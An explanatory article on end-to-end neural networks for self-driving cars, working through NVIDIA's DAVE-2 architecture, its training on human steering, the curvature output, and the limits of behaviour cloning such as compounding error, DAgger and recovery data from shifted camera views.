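# End-to-end deep learning for self-driving cars: how a network maps camera pixels to steering, and how safe it is

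## What does it mean to train a car end to end?

In end-to-end driving, one trained neural network turns a self-driving car's camera images directly into a driving command, such as a steering angle. Engineers record people driving and pair each camera image with the driver's steering at that moment. A training procedure then adjusts the network until its steering resembles the drivers'. Engineers do not program the network to find lane markings or plan a path. The idea dates from the late 1980s, and for most of the time since, only a few research groups pursued it. As of late 2026, it steers cars sold to the public.

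In the older design, the modular pipeline, separate programs each do part of the job and pass their results on. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar). Perception picks out objects and lanes, prediction estimates what other road users will do next, planning chooses a path, and control works the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) explains that many pipelines also rely on a detailed map, which reduces the work the perception software has to do. A module may contain a neural network, but the design is still modular because people decided where each stage ends and what it passes to the next.

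That division makes faults easier to trace. If a car brakes for a shadow, engineers can check the perception module's output, find a phantom object, and repair or replace only that module. But errors also pass from one module to the next. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and then to a collision.

### How a network learns to steer

A neural network is a long calculation. For a camera image, its inputs are numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function that squashes or clips it. It repeats this in each layer, and the last layer outputs one or a few numbers, which in a steering network represent how sharply to turn. Random weights produce useless output, so training is the process of finding better ones.

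DAVE-2, a steering network from the chip company NVIDIA, shows the procedure in a simple form. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, gave the network an image, compared its steering command with the human driver's, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. The quantity they reduced was the mean squared error:

error = average over all images of (network's command − desired command)²

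The desired command is the human driver's own or, for images the team had artificially shifted or rotated, a corrected one. The difference between the network's command and the desired one is squared, so a miss twice as large adds four times as much to the error. A method called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

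Behaviour cloning means training a network to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. The training objective has no terms for lanes, traffic rules or collisions, so the network learns about staying on the road only to the extent that this helps it predict what the driver did.

DAVE-2 is also a convolutional neural network, or CNN. A CNN slides a small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, over the whole image and uses the same few weights at each position. A filter that responds to a road edge on the left also responds to a similar edge on the right. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for every number in the previous layer, would have to learn the two edges separately. Later layers of a CNN combine the filters' outputs to detect larger patterns.

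### From a campus path to cars on sale

The first well-known steering network was ALVINN ("Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network"), a tiny, fully connected network built at Carnegie Mellon University (Pomerleau, 1989). It took 1,217 input numbers from a video camera and a laser range finder, passed them through 29 units, and produced 46 outputs, 45 of which stood for directions from sharp left to sharp right. It steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through campus woodland at half a metre per second. A conventional vision program from the same university drove the course about as accurately and twice as fast, though on a faster computer. Pomerleau's stronger point was that the network saved labour, since it trained in half an hour, while colleagues had needed many months of tuning by hand to reach a similar level.

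Pomerleau trained this first ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each labelled with the direction that would bring the van back to the road's centre, so the network did not learn by imitating a driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes his follow-up work, in which a smaller network did learn by imitation. It trained on about five minutes of a person's driving and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

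In 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a six-month project called DAVE to try the idea off road. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, describes the project's radio-controlled truck, which was half a metre long and carried two cameras. A person wearing video goggles steered it around obstacles in parks, backyards and building sites, and the team trained a CNN on 95,000 pairs of images from those runs. The CNN's shared filters made it practical to use much larger images. DAVE's first layer took nearly 52,000 inputs but had only 276 adjustable values, while ALVINN's needed about 35,000 weights for 1,217 inputs.

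DAVE's results also show why the test method matters. In an open-loop test, researchers replay recorded driving and compare the network's output with what the human did, without letting the output control a car. LeCun and colleagues sorted steering into left, straight and right, and found that the network disagreed with the driver on 35.8% of the test frames. The score counts a disagreement as an error even when both choices are acceptable, such as passing a tree on either side or starting a turn a little sooner or later. The team considered actual runs the best measure. Such runs are closed-loop tests, in which the network's output moves a real or simulated car and so changes the next image it receives. DAVE did avoid obstacles in its runs, but Bojarski and colleagues later recalled that it crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

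Modular systems did better over the following decade. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces today's self-driving industry to DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest on the streets of an abandoned military base where lidar proved crucial and the organisers supplied dense waypoints along the route. Meanwhile, graphics processors made large CNNs practical. Two members of the DAVE team, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in 2015 and tried again with a full-sized car. DAVE-2, a nine-layer CNN with about 250,000 weights, learned from some 72 hours of recorded driving and steered on public roads in New Jersey using a single camera. NVIDIA later renamed it PilotNet, and by 2020 it output a trajectory, the path the car should follow, which a separate controller turned into steering.

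Few people then expected products soon. In *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Janai, Güney and colleagues (2017) judged that full autonomy in arbitrarily complex surroundings was still decades away. The first change was in scale, as companies with large fleets could train on millions of hours of driving. In 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules in its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software with a neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in December 2026 that FSD now has 1.7 million paying customers (*Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027*, 2026). In its announcement of the version that began to reach US cars in November, Tesla still calls the software an "end-to-end driving network" (quoted in *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026).

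Other carmakers are buying the technology from outside firms. Mercedes-Benz has agreed to put a system from Wayve, a London start-up, into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offers paid rides in about a dozen cities. It also uses end-to-end learning, but says it still needs conventional rules and maps to ensure safety (Reuters, via TimesLIVE).

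The term "end-to-end" has broadened over time. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it "overloaded" because many current systems keep distinct internal parts. These systems still count as end-to-end because their makers train the parts together, with the final driving behaviour as the goal.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The same kind of network can run in a car whose driver must watch the road and in a car with nobody at the wheel. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sets out the six-level scale usually used to distinguish them. The table is based on the plain-language version in *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

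| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or steps in briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and stays fully responsible |
| 3 | Handles all the driving while it is on | Stays available and takes over on request |
| 4 | Handles all the driving within a limited service area | Rides |
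| 5 | Handles all the driving on every road, in all conditions | Rides |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. At Level 4 the car can run without a driver, but only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for.

The scale does not rank cars by how well they drive. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that a car might drive just as a robotaxi does and still be Level 2 because its manufacturer holds a human supervisor responsible. Tesla's customers have that responsibility. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 as driver assistance, with the driver still responsible, although Tesla also offers rides without supervision in Austin, Texas. Terms like "autonomous" and "self-driving" don't reliably show whether a human is supervising. In *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in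 London*, Lewis (2026) described Uber and Wayve's rides as the country's first autonomous ones, but drivers stayed on board. NHTSA avoids the term "self-driving" for higher levels of automation, partly because people often misapply it to cars they still have to supervise.

Whether a person supervises the car affects what its safety record can prove. If a supervised car goes a long way without crashing, both the network and the person deserve credit, and the crash count alone cannot show how often the person prevented a crash. Driverless miles remove that doubt, but only for the places and conditions in which the cars operate.

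### Why build it this way, and why worry?

Bojarski and colleagues argued in 2016 for training all the steps at once. In a pipeline, engineers may tune a lane detector to score well at detecting lanes. People choose such intermediate goals partly because they are easy to understand, and a better score on them need not produce better driving. In a single network, training adjusts every layer to reduce the steering error, so each layer learns to compute whatever helps the steering. The researchers expected this to give better performance and smaller networks.

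Their 2020 paper added an argument about lost information. In Kapse's example, a perception module may pass on only a box around an object and a label such as "pedestrian", so the planner never receives the rest of the scene. Some roads are also too hard to write rules for. The NVIDIA group photographed a highway bridge near its office that had clear markings at one point and confusing, patched paving 50 metres further on. A programmer could write rules for driving the first stretch but would struggle with the second. PilotNet learned from examples alone and drove passably even on a snow-covered road.

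In 2016 much of this was a forecast. The team had not compared DAVE-2 side by side with a modular system. They trained it only to stay in lane, and its road-test score excluded lane changes and turns between roads. Commercial adoption has since shown that the approach can scale, which was one of the group's open questions. It is harder to say whether it is safer. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters in 2026 that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy than modular ones, but that he would not call either technology safer.

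Nobody writes the rules that an end-to-end network drives by, which is the appeal of the method but also means that nobody can read them. Pomerleau had seen it as an advantage that the data, rather than the programmer, determined which features of the image mattered. Then he trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had learned to steer largely by the ditch, which was now on the left. He found the cause by examining the network's five hidden units.

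Nobody can inspect a quarter of a million weights in that way, and current driving networks are far larger than DAVE-2. By 2020 the NVIDIA group had concluded that high performance inevitably means losing fine-grained explainability, and that developers would have to accept this. The developers' customers may find it harder to accept. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a people-mover by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the most advanced available, but told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

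In the 2016 paper, Bojarski and colleagues displayed the output of DAVE-2's first two layers for two pictures. In the output for an unpaved road, the road's outline stood out clearly, although nobody had trained the network to find outlines. The output for a forest was mostly noise. At the end of the paper, they wrote that the network still needed to become more robust, and that the field still lacked adequate ways to verify that robustness and to see the network's internal processing steps.

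## How does a network turn camera pixels into a steering command?

Thirty times a second, DAVE-2 took one still image from a camera behind the windscreen and output one number for how sharply the car should turn. The calculation uses only multiplication, addition and one simple clipping rule, so a reader can follow a single frame through it and check the network's published size by hand.

### Preparing the image

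Bojarski and colleagues cropped each picture to a wide rectangle below the horizon and shrank it to 66 rows of 200 pixels before feeding it to the network. The sky has little bearing on steering, as Bojarski and colleagues noted in 2020, and a smaller image needs less calculation.

Three numbers describe each pixel. Many cameras and screens use amounts of red, green and blue, but the NVIDIA team used a format called YUV, in which Y is brightness and U and V together give the colour. The computer stores each of the three in its own 66 × 200 grid, or plane, so a frame enters the network as 3 × 66 × 200 = 39,600 numbers.

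The first layer, normalisation, only rescales these numbers, using a formula that training does not change. The 2016 paper does not give the formula. Kocić, Jovičić and Drndarević (2019), in *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving*, rebuilt the network for a driving simulator and used a common one. They divided each value by 255, the largest a pixel can have, and subtracted 0.5, so a value of 204 becomes 0.3. All the inputs then lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which helps training converge.

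### Filters, strides and feature maps

A filter slides over the image, and at each position the computer multiplies each of the filter's weights by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) calls the resulting grid of sums a feature map. It shows where in the image a pattern occurs and how strongly.

Suppose a made-up filter, three pixels by three, has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Where dark asphalt (−0.3 after normalisation) meets white paint (0.4) on the right, the weighted sum is 3 × 0.4 − 3 × (−0.3) = 2.1. The sum is zero on plain asphalt and −2.1 at an edge from bright to dark, so a positive sum indicates an edge that goes from dark to bright, from left to right.

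A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative number with zero. Without some such step between layers, any stack of them would amount to a single weighted sum. The 2016 DAVE-2 paper doesn't name the rule its network used, but *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes a debugging tool that NVIDIA built for its steering networks, and that tool reads feature maps after a ReLU.

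Each filter in DAVE-2's first layer covers five by five pixels across all three planes, so it has 75 weights, plus an adjustable constant called a bias. The layer has 24 filters, each of which produces one feature map. Training set the weights, and the team chose the number and size of the filters by experiment.

The stride is the distance the filter moves between sums. A stride of 2 skips every other position and roughly halves the height and width of the map. Dumoulin and Visin give the rule for a filter that stays inside the image:

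output size = (input size − filter size) / stride, rounded down, + 1

For the first layer's height, (66 − 5) / 2 is 30.5, which rounds down to 30, and adding 1 gives 31 rows. The same calculation for the width gives 98 columns.

Each filter in the second layer covers a five-by-five patch of all 24 maps at once, so it has 600 weights. It can respond to a combination of simpler patterns, such as two edges a certain distance apart. Three layers use five-by-five filters with a stride of 2, and two more use three-by-three filters with a stride of 1. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) includes a diagram of the network with its map sizes, and the rule reproduces all of them. The last column of the table counts weights and biases together.

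| Layer | Filter and stride | Output (maps × height × width) | Numbers passed on | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | none | 3 × 66 × 200 | 39,600 | 0 |
| Convolution 1 | 5×5, stride 2 | 24 × 31 × 98 | 72,912 | 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 5×5, stride 2 | 36 × 14 × 47 | 23,688 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5×5, stride 2 | 48 × 5 × 22 | 5,280 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 3×3, stride 1 | 64 × 3 × 20 | 3,840 | 27,712 |
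| Convolution 5 | 3×3, stride 1 | 64 × 1 × 18 | 1,152 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected 1 | none | 100 | 100 | 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | none | 50 | 50 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | none | 10 | 10 | 510 |
| Output | none | 1 | 1 | 11 |

After the fifth convolution, the feature maps are one row high and 18 columns wide. Each of the 18 positions draws on a patch of the input 61 pixels square, nearly the full height of the image and a little under a third of its width. The convolutions therefore reduce the picture to a left-to-right strip with 64 measurements at each position.

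The network flattens the strip into a list of 1,152 numbers and passes it to the fully connected layers. The first of these layers has 100 units and is where the network starts to treat left and right differently, since each unit can give the response to a road edge a positive weight on one side of the image and a negative weight on the other. The next layers reduce the result to 50 numbers, then 10, then one.

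The designers roughly intended the convolutional layers to process the image and the fully connected layers to control the steering. But Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that these roles can't be cleanly separated, because all the layers are trained together.

### Where the 250,000 weights are

The last column of the table adds up to 252,219, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 250,000. The first fully connected layer holds the largest share, 46%, because it uses a separate weight for each connection between its 1,152 inputs and 100 units. This gives it 115,200 weights, plus 100 biases.

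The second convolution does about half of the calculation. It has under a tenth of the network's weights but applies each of them at 14 × 47 = 658 positions, which takes about 14 million multiplications per frame. The whole network needs about 27 million, which matches the number of connections given in the 2016 paper.

The diagram labels the flattened list "1164 neurons", which has misled people who rebuilt the network. The list actually has 64 × 1 × 18 = 1,152 values. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) treats the label as an additional trained layer of 1,164 units. That layer alone would need 1.3 million weights and would make the network more than six times its published size. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) connects the list directly to the 100-unit layer. Its version has about 265,000 parameters, with a slightly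 wider fifth convolution. Leaving out the extra layer fits NVIDIA's totals, so the label is probably a mistake.

The design is still in use. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained a network of this type as a teacher for smaller ones. They counted about 107,000 ReLU units, which matches the table.

### Why the output is 1/r

The final number is 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car would trace if the steering stayed the same. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, and a gentle one of 1,000 metres gives 0.001. The number is negative for left turns and positive for right turns.

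The radius r would make a poor target. On a straight road it is infinite, which no network can output. When a driver goes from steering very slightly left to very slightly right, r jumps from a huge negative number to a huge positive one, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero. Errors in r are also a poor measure of danger. Mistaking a radius of 1,000 metres for 2,000 makes almost no difference to the car but would count as an error of 1,000, while mistaking 10 metres for 20 could put the car off the road but would count as an error of only 10. With 1/r, the errors are 0.0005 and 0.05, so the dangerous one is a hundred times larger.

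Bojarski and colleagues also wanted a command that did not depend on the car. The link between 1/r and the angle of the front wheels comes from the bicycle model, which treats the two wheels on each axle as one and ignores tyre slip. Ghalan and colleagues use it in the form: turning rate = speed × tan(wheel angle) / wheelbase, where the wheelbase is the distance between the axles. On a circle the turning rate is also speed / r, so the speed cancels:

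1/r = tan(wheel angle) / wheelbase

The simulated Tesla Model 3 in their study has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres. A bend of radius 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02 per metre, so tan(wheel angle) must be 3.005 × 0.02 = 0.0601, and the front wheels turn by about 3.4 degrees. A smaller car with a wheelbase of 2.6 metres needs 3.0 degrees for the same bend. The network can output a curvature of 0.02 for both cars and leave other software to convert it to a wheel angle.

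Even small errors in these numbers matter. By the same model, a steady error of 0.001 in 1/r moves the car about 1.25 metres sideways over 50 metres of road, enough to take many cars out of their lane if nothing corrects it. In practice, the network can correct the drift when the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later.

Real cars also depart from the bicycle model. According to the 2020 paper, the path a given steering angle produces varies with factors such as the car's dynamics, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. This was one reason NVIDIA later had the network output a trajectory instead.

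### What one correction does

The last layer gives the simplest example of how training reduces the squared error. Suppose only one of its ten inputs is active, with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 0.04. The output is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020, a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres. The recorded driver steered 0.010, a bend with a radius of 100 metres, so the network's turn is too sharp by 0.010.

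The slope of the squared error with respect to this weight is 2 × miss × input, or 2 × 0.010 × 0.5 = 0.010. It is positive, so lowering the weight lowers the error. The training program multiplies the slope by a small step size, such as 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight, lowering it from 0.040 to 0.039. The same frame would now produce 0.0195, so the miss has shrunk by 5% and the squared error by about 10%.

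If the input had been zero, the weight would not have changed, because it did not contribute to the error. Backpropagation applies the same reasoning to the earlier layers, working backward. A weight in a first-layer filter is used in 31 × 98 = 3,038 sums per feature map, so its correction adds up its effects through all of them.

Training programs usually average the corrections over a small batch of images before applying them, and they keep each change small because a change that helps with one frame may hurt on another. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) describes it and its variants as the usual way to train such networks.

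### When two different actions are both right

Squared error has a weakness that more data does not cure. Imagine a fork where half the recorded drivers went left, with 1/r = −0.02, and half went right, with 1/r = 0.02. The images look the same, so the network must give one answer, y, for all of them. Its average error is

½(y + 0.02)² + ½(y − 0.02)² = y² + 0.0004

The error is smallest at y = 0, which means driving straight ahead into whatever separates the two roads. A network that always took the right-hand road would drive safely but have an error of 0.0008, twice as large. If seven drivers in ten went right, the error would be smallest at y = 0.008, a mild right turn that follows neither road.

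In general, the output that minimises squared error is the average of the actions people took in situations that look alike to the network. Averaging is often useful, for example when it smooths out differences of a few centimetres in how drivers follow the centre of a lane. It fails when the good actions are far apart and the action between them is bad. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) describes this failure in robots, where a network trained this way outputs zero when the two choices are opposite. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) adds that a real network may instead learn only one of the options.

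Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023), in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, tested for the effect on a real road. They combined PilotNet's layers with several kinds of output and trained each version on 460 kilometres of human driving, mostly on gravel rally roads in Estonia. Each version then steered a Lexus in both directions along a 4.3-kilometre stretch it had not been trained on. One version output a single steering angle, as DAVE-2 did. The others scored many possible angles or predicted several likely ones, then picked the best. At three places where a side road joined, the single-output version swerved towards the side road 89% of the time, while the others did so 33% to 66% of the time.

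The evidence is limited because each version made only nine passes. The team also trained the single-output version on absolute rather than squared error, which is minimized by the median of the drivers' actions, not the mean. The swerves were also slight because few of the recorded drivers had taken the side roads.

The same version needed the fewest interventions from the safety driver, five in an hour compared with seven to fourteen for the others, and its steering commands were among the smoothest. Balesni and colleagues concluded that following a road presents too few real choices for the averaging problem to matter much, and that a single output learns the common, simple situations from less data.

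Junctions are harder because similar views can call for different turns. Machado and Antonelo recorded a program driving 34 routes through a simulated town and trained networks on a plain overhead view that did not show the route, so the recordings contained different turns from similar-looking places. A network trained on squared error took exactly the same path every time it started from the same spot. They also trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains, so different noise can lead to different valid turns. On its own, the diffusion model did worse in the training town, averaging 52 distance units before a failure, compared with 125 for the squared-error network. A version that also used squared error during training, but not while driving, averaged 305. This version took about six times as long as the squared-error network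 to choose each action. The simulation ignored red lights and stop signs.

Diffusion models and their relatives do not fully remove the problem. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that turns noise into actions smoothly cannot give much probability to many widely separated actions. Either its output changes very abruptly at certain points, or some outputs land in the gaps between the good actions.

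A simpler remedy is to give the network the intended direction, such as "turn left", as an additional input. Drivers who went left at the fork and drivers who went right then become separate cases, and the average steering angle within each is sensible. This needs recordings with the turns labelled, and it doesn't help when the choice has nothing to do with the route, such as which side of a tree to pass.

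### Which frames the network learned from

DAVE-2 had no such input, and NVIDIA avoided most of the difficulty through its choice of data. Most of the team's 72 hours of driving came from central New Jersey, with highway recordings from Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York. The recordings covered day and night, rain, snow and fog, tunnels, unpaved roads and residential streets with parked cars. The team told its drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as they normally would.

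The team labelled the recordings by road type, weather and what the driver was doing. For training they kept only the parts where the driver was staying in a lane, and discarded lane changes and turns. This removed many of the moments when two drivers would steer differently given the same view, but it also left the network with no examples of lane changes or turns to learn from.

They took ten frames a second from the remaining video. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car moves about 2.8 metres between frames, and a faster rate would mostly have added near-copies. The full 72 hours would have yielded 2.6 million frames at this rate, so the remaining video yielded fewer original frames.

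NVIDIA also included a larger share of curves than the drivers had encountered, because most driving is nearly straight and a network can score well while ignoring bends. Suppose 95 frames in 100 show a straight road and five show a bend of radius 100 metres. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.000005, but the car leaves the road at the first bend. With 30 bends in every 100 frames, the same network's error is six times as large. The paper does not give the proportion NVIDIA chose.

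Kocić and colleagues faced a similar imbalance in their simulator, whose looped track had more left bends than right. They added a mirror image of every frame, with the sign of the steering angle reversed, because the network would otherwise have learned to pull left on straight road.

The NVIDIA team's shifted and rotated images then gave the network examples of a car that was out of position.

### What the network lacked

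DAVE-2 processed each frame separately and kept no information from earlier ones. A single image can show a car ahead but gives little sign of whether it is parked or moving. Once a lorry hides a lane marking, the network also has no record of where the marking was. Machado and Antonelo gave their networks the last four frames together to supply some of the missing information about movement.

The network's single output, 1/r, controlled only the steering, so the network could not slow the car if it approached a bend too fast. The test car's adaptive cruise control, a standard feature that keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle in front, worked the throttle and brakes. The two systems could work side by side because 1/r describes the shape of a path, not how fast to drive along it.

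The network's input also included no route or destination, and it could not start a turn, so on local roads the safety driver had to take over at intersections.

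## Why is copying a human driver not enough?

Behaviour cloning trains a network on images recorded while a human drove. Once the network steers, its own commands affect what the camera records next. If it steers slightly too far left on a straight road, the car is soon 20 centimetres off its usual line, and the view differs a little from the training images. The network's output is less reliable there, so its next error is likely to be larger and to make the view even less familiar. Researchers call this compounding error. It is a kind of distribution shift caused by the network's own driving.

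Bojarski and colleagues, who developed DAVE-2, wrote in 2016 that a network trained only on human driving would slowly drift off the road because it would not have learned how to recover from mistakes. Good drivers provide few examples of recovery, since they rarely get into a bad position.

### How fast small errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. They divided a task into T steps and gave each step a cost between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible). A mistake is a step where the network picks a different action from the expert's, and ε is the share of steps with a mistake when researchers test the network on the expert's own drives. The bound is

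network's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The argument is roughly this. Until its first mistake, the network does what the expert would do, so it receives the same views and makes mistakes at the tested rate. The chance of any mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where the test result no longer applies, and in the worst case every remaining step adds 1 to the cost. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

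A minute of driving at ten decisions a second has 600 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the network would average 0.6 mistakes a minute on the views the expert encounters, but the bound allows an extra penalty of up to 600² × 0.001 = 360, out of a possible 600. For a two-minute drive, the bound quadruples to 1,440, which exceeds the maximum possible penalty of 1,200, so it no longer guarantees anything.

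Most tasks will stay well below the T²ε ceiling, but some do show this kind of growth. One example is a program that must keep repeating the same yes-or-no answer and reads its own last answer each time. Once in a thousand steps it flips the answer by mistake, then repeats the wrong one until it flips again. A formula for a case of this kind, quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), gives about 126 wrong answers in 600 steps.

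Driving is usually more forgiving, because a driver can correct a small error. Ross and colleagues captured this with a number u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a slight wobble u is small. For a plunge into a ditch it may be as large as T, since every remaining step is lost. If the network makes mistakes at rate ε on the views that its own driving produces, then

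network's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

We can see why by replacing the expert with the network one step at a time. At first, the expert drives all 600 steps. Then the network drives the first step and the expert drives the rest, then the network drives the first two, and so on until the network drives the whole way. Each change gives the network one more step, where it disagrees with the expert with average probability ε. A disagreement adds at most u, so T changes add at most uTε in total.

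In the example, the extra cost falls from 360 to 0.6 with u = 1 and to 3 with u = 5, but stays at 360 with u = 600, so the improvement depends entirely on mistakes being recoverable. The comparison also slightly overstates the improvement because it uses 0.001 for both error rates. The first rate is measured on the expert's views and the second on the network's own, where a low rate is harder to achieve.

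### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation", to bring down the error rate on the network's own views. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first network on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and for every view it reaches the expert gives the action they would have taken.
3. The engineers add these views and answers to all the earlier data and train a new network.
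4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the network that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor first network does not fill the data with situations a better one would never meet.

Ross and colleagues tried this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The controller was a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 × 19 image. More laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. DAgger collected about one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off. A single track at a fixed speed is far easier than a public road, but in this test more data helped only when it included situations that the controller itself got into.

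DAgger is awkward to use in a real car. The expert has to give steering commands while the car follows the network's. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this as mentally demanding. The method also depends on letting the early networks drive into bad situations. It suits simulators better, and researchers have used it to train some steering networks that they then formally verified.

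### Do the bounds apply to steering?

Behaviour cloning often works better than T²ε suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task, with no further questions to the expert:

- The training error is the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action.
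- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.
- Some setting of the network's weights would reproduce the expert exactly.
- The network uses the same weights at every step.

The improvement comes from analysing whole drives instead of single steps. After training on n recorded drives, the chance that the network departs from the expert anywhere in a new drive is proportional to 1/n, however long the drive is. A departure adds at most T to the total error, so the extra error is proportional to T/n rather than T²/n. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert.

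DAVE-2 met only the last condition. NVIDIA trained it on squared error, and its human drivers did not always steer the same way. No setting of the network's weights could reproduce their steering exactly, because the drivers could see movement and use their mirrors, while the network received one cropped still image. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can return when the expert's actions vary. They also accept that, in practice, copying is probably unstable and asking an expert again probably helps.

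Steering is harder to analyze because curvature is continuous. If the driver steers 0.0100 and the network outputs 0.0101, the difference hardly matters, but the bounds above count it as a mistake. Nearly every step is then a mistake, so ε is close to 1 and T²ε guarantees nothing. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore studied the size of the errors in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They proved that in some systems small errors grow exponentially, at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power T, until they reach a ceiling. That factor is roughly 130 after 100 steps.

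This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a single disturbance dies away on its own. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. In driving, these could be two cars that handle differently, each with its own expert driver. Each expert's corrections steady their own car but would make the other swing wider and wider. A network that copies the recordings closely may therefore learn the wrong corrections for the car it is in. The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth network with one fixed answer per view, which roughly describes DAVE-2.

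Simchowitz and colleagues built these systems to be difficult, and a real car may not behave like them, so their work is more useful for what it shows about remedies. In a simulation of one such system, errors grew fastest for a network trained on squared error. A diffusion model did better, especially when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. All of them eventually did worse than applying no control. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning is enough if the expert's recordings cover nearby situations widely enough. NVIDIA's drivers did not provide that coverage, so the DAVE-2 team created it artificially.

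### How DAVE-2 learned to recover

The recording car had three cameras behind its windscreen, but the finished network used only the centre one. The left camera's picture resembles what the centre camera would record if the car were further left in its lane. The team paired that picture with a command to steer further right than the driver had, and did the opposite for the right camera. Pomerleau had used the same idea for ALVINN, altering images to show the road as it would look from a van that had strayed from the centre.

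Side cameras provide only two fixed shifts. To create others, software altered the picture from the nearest camera. Doing this exactly would require the distance to every point in the scene, which the team did not have. They assumed instead that everything below the horizon lay on flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away. For a sideways shift, the geometry then gives a simple rule:

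sideways movement in the image = rows below the horizon × (shift of the car / height of the camera)

If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the car shifts 0.5 metres sideways, a point 60 rows below the horizon moves 20 pixels. A point six rows below the horizon, much further up the road, moves two. Points above the horizon do not move. The software imitated a rotation of the car by moving all the pixels left or right by the same amount.

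The assumption fails for anything that stands up from the road. The foot of a lamp post is on the ground, so the rule moves it correctly. But the rule treats the middle of the post as road further away and moves it less, so the post appears to lean. Cars, trees and buildings are distorted too. In 2016 the team reported that these distortions were not a big problem for training.

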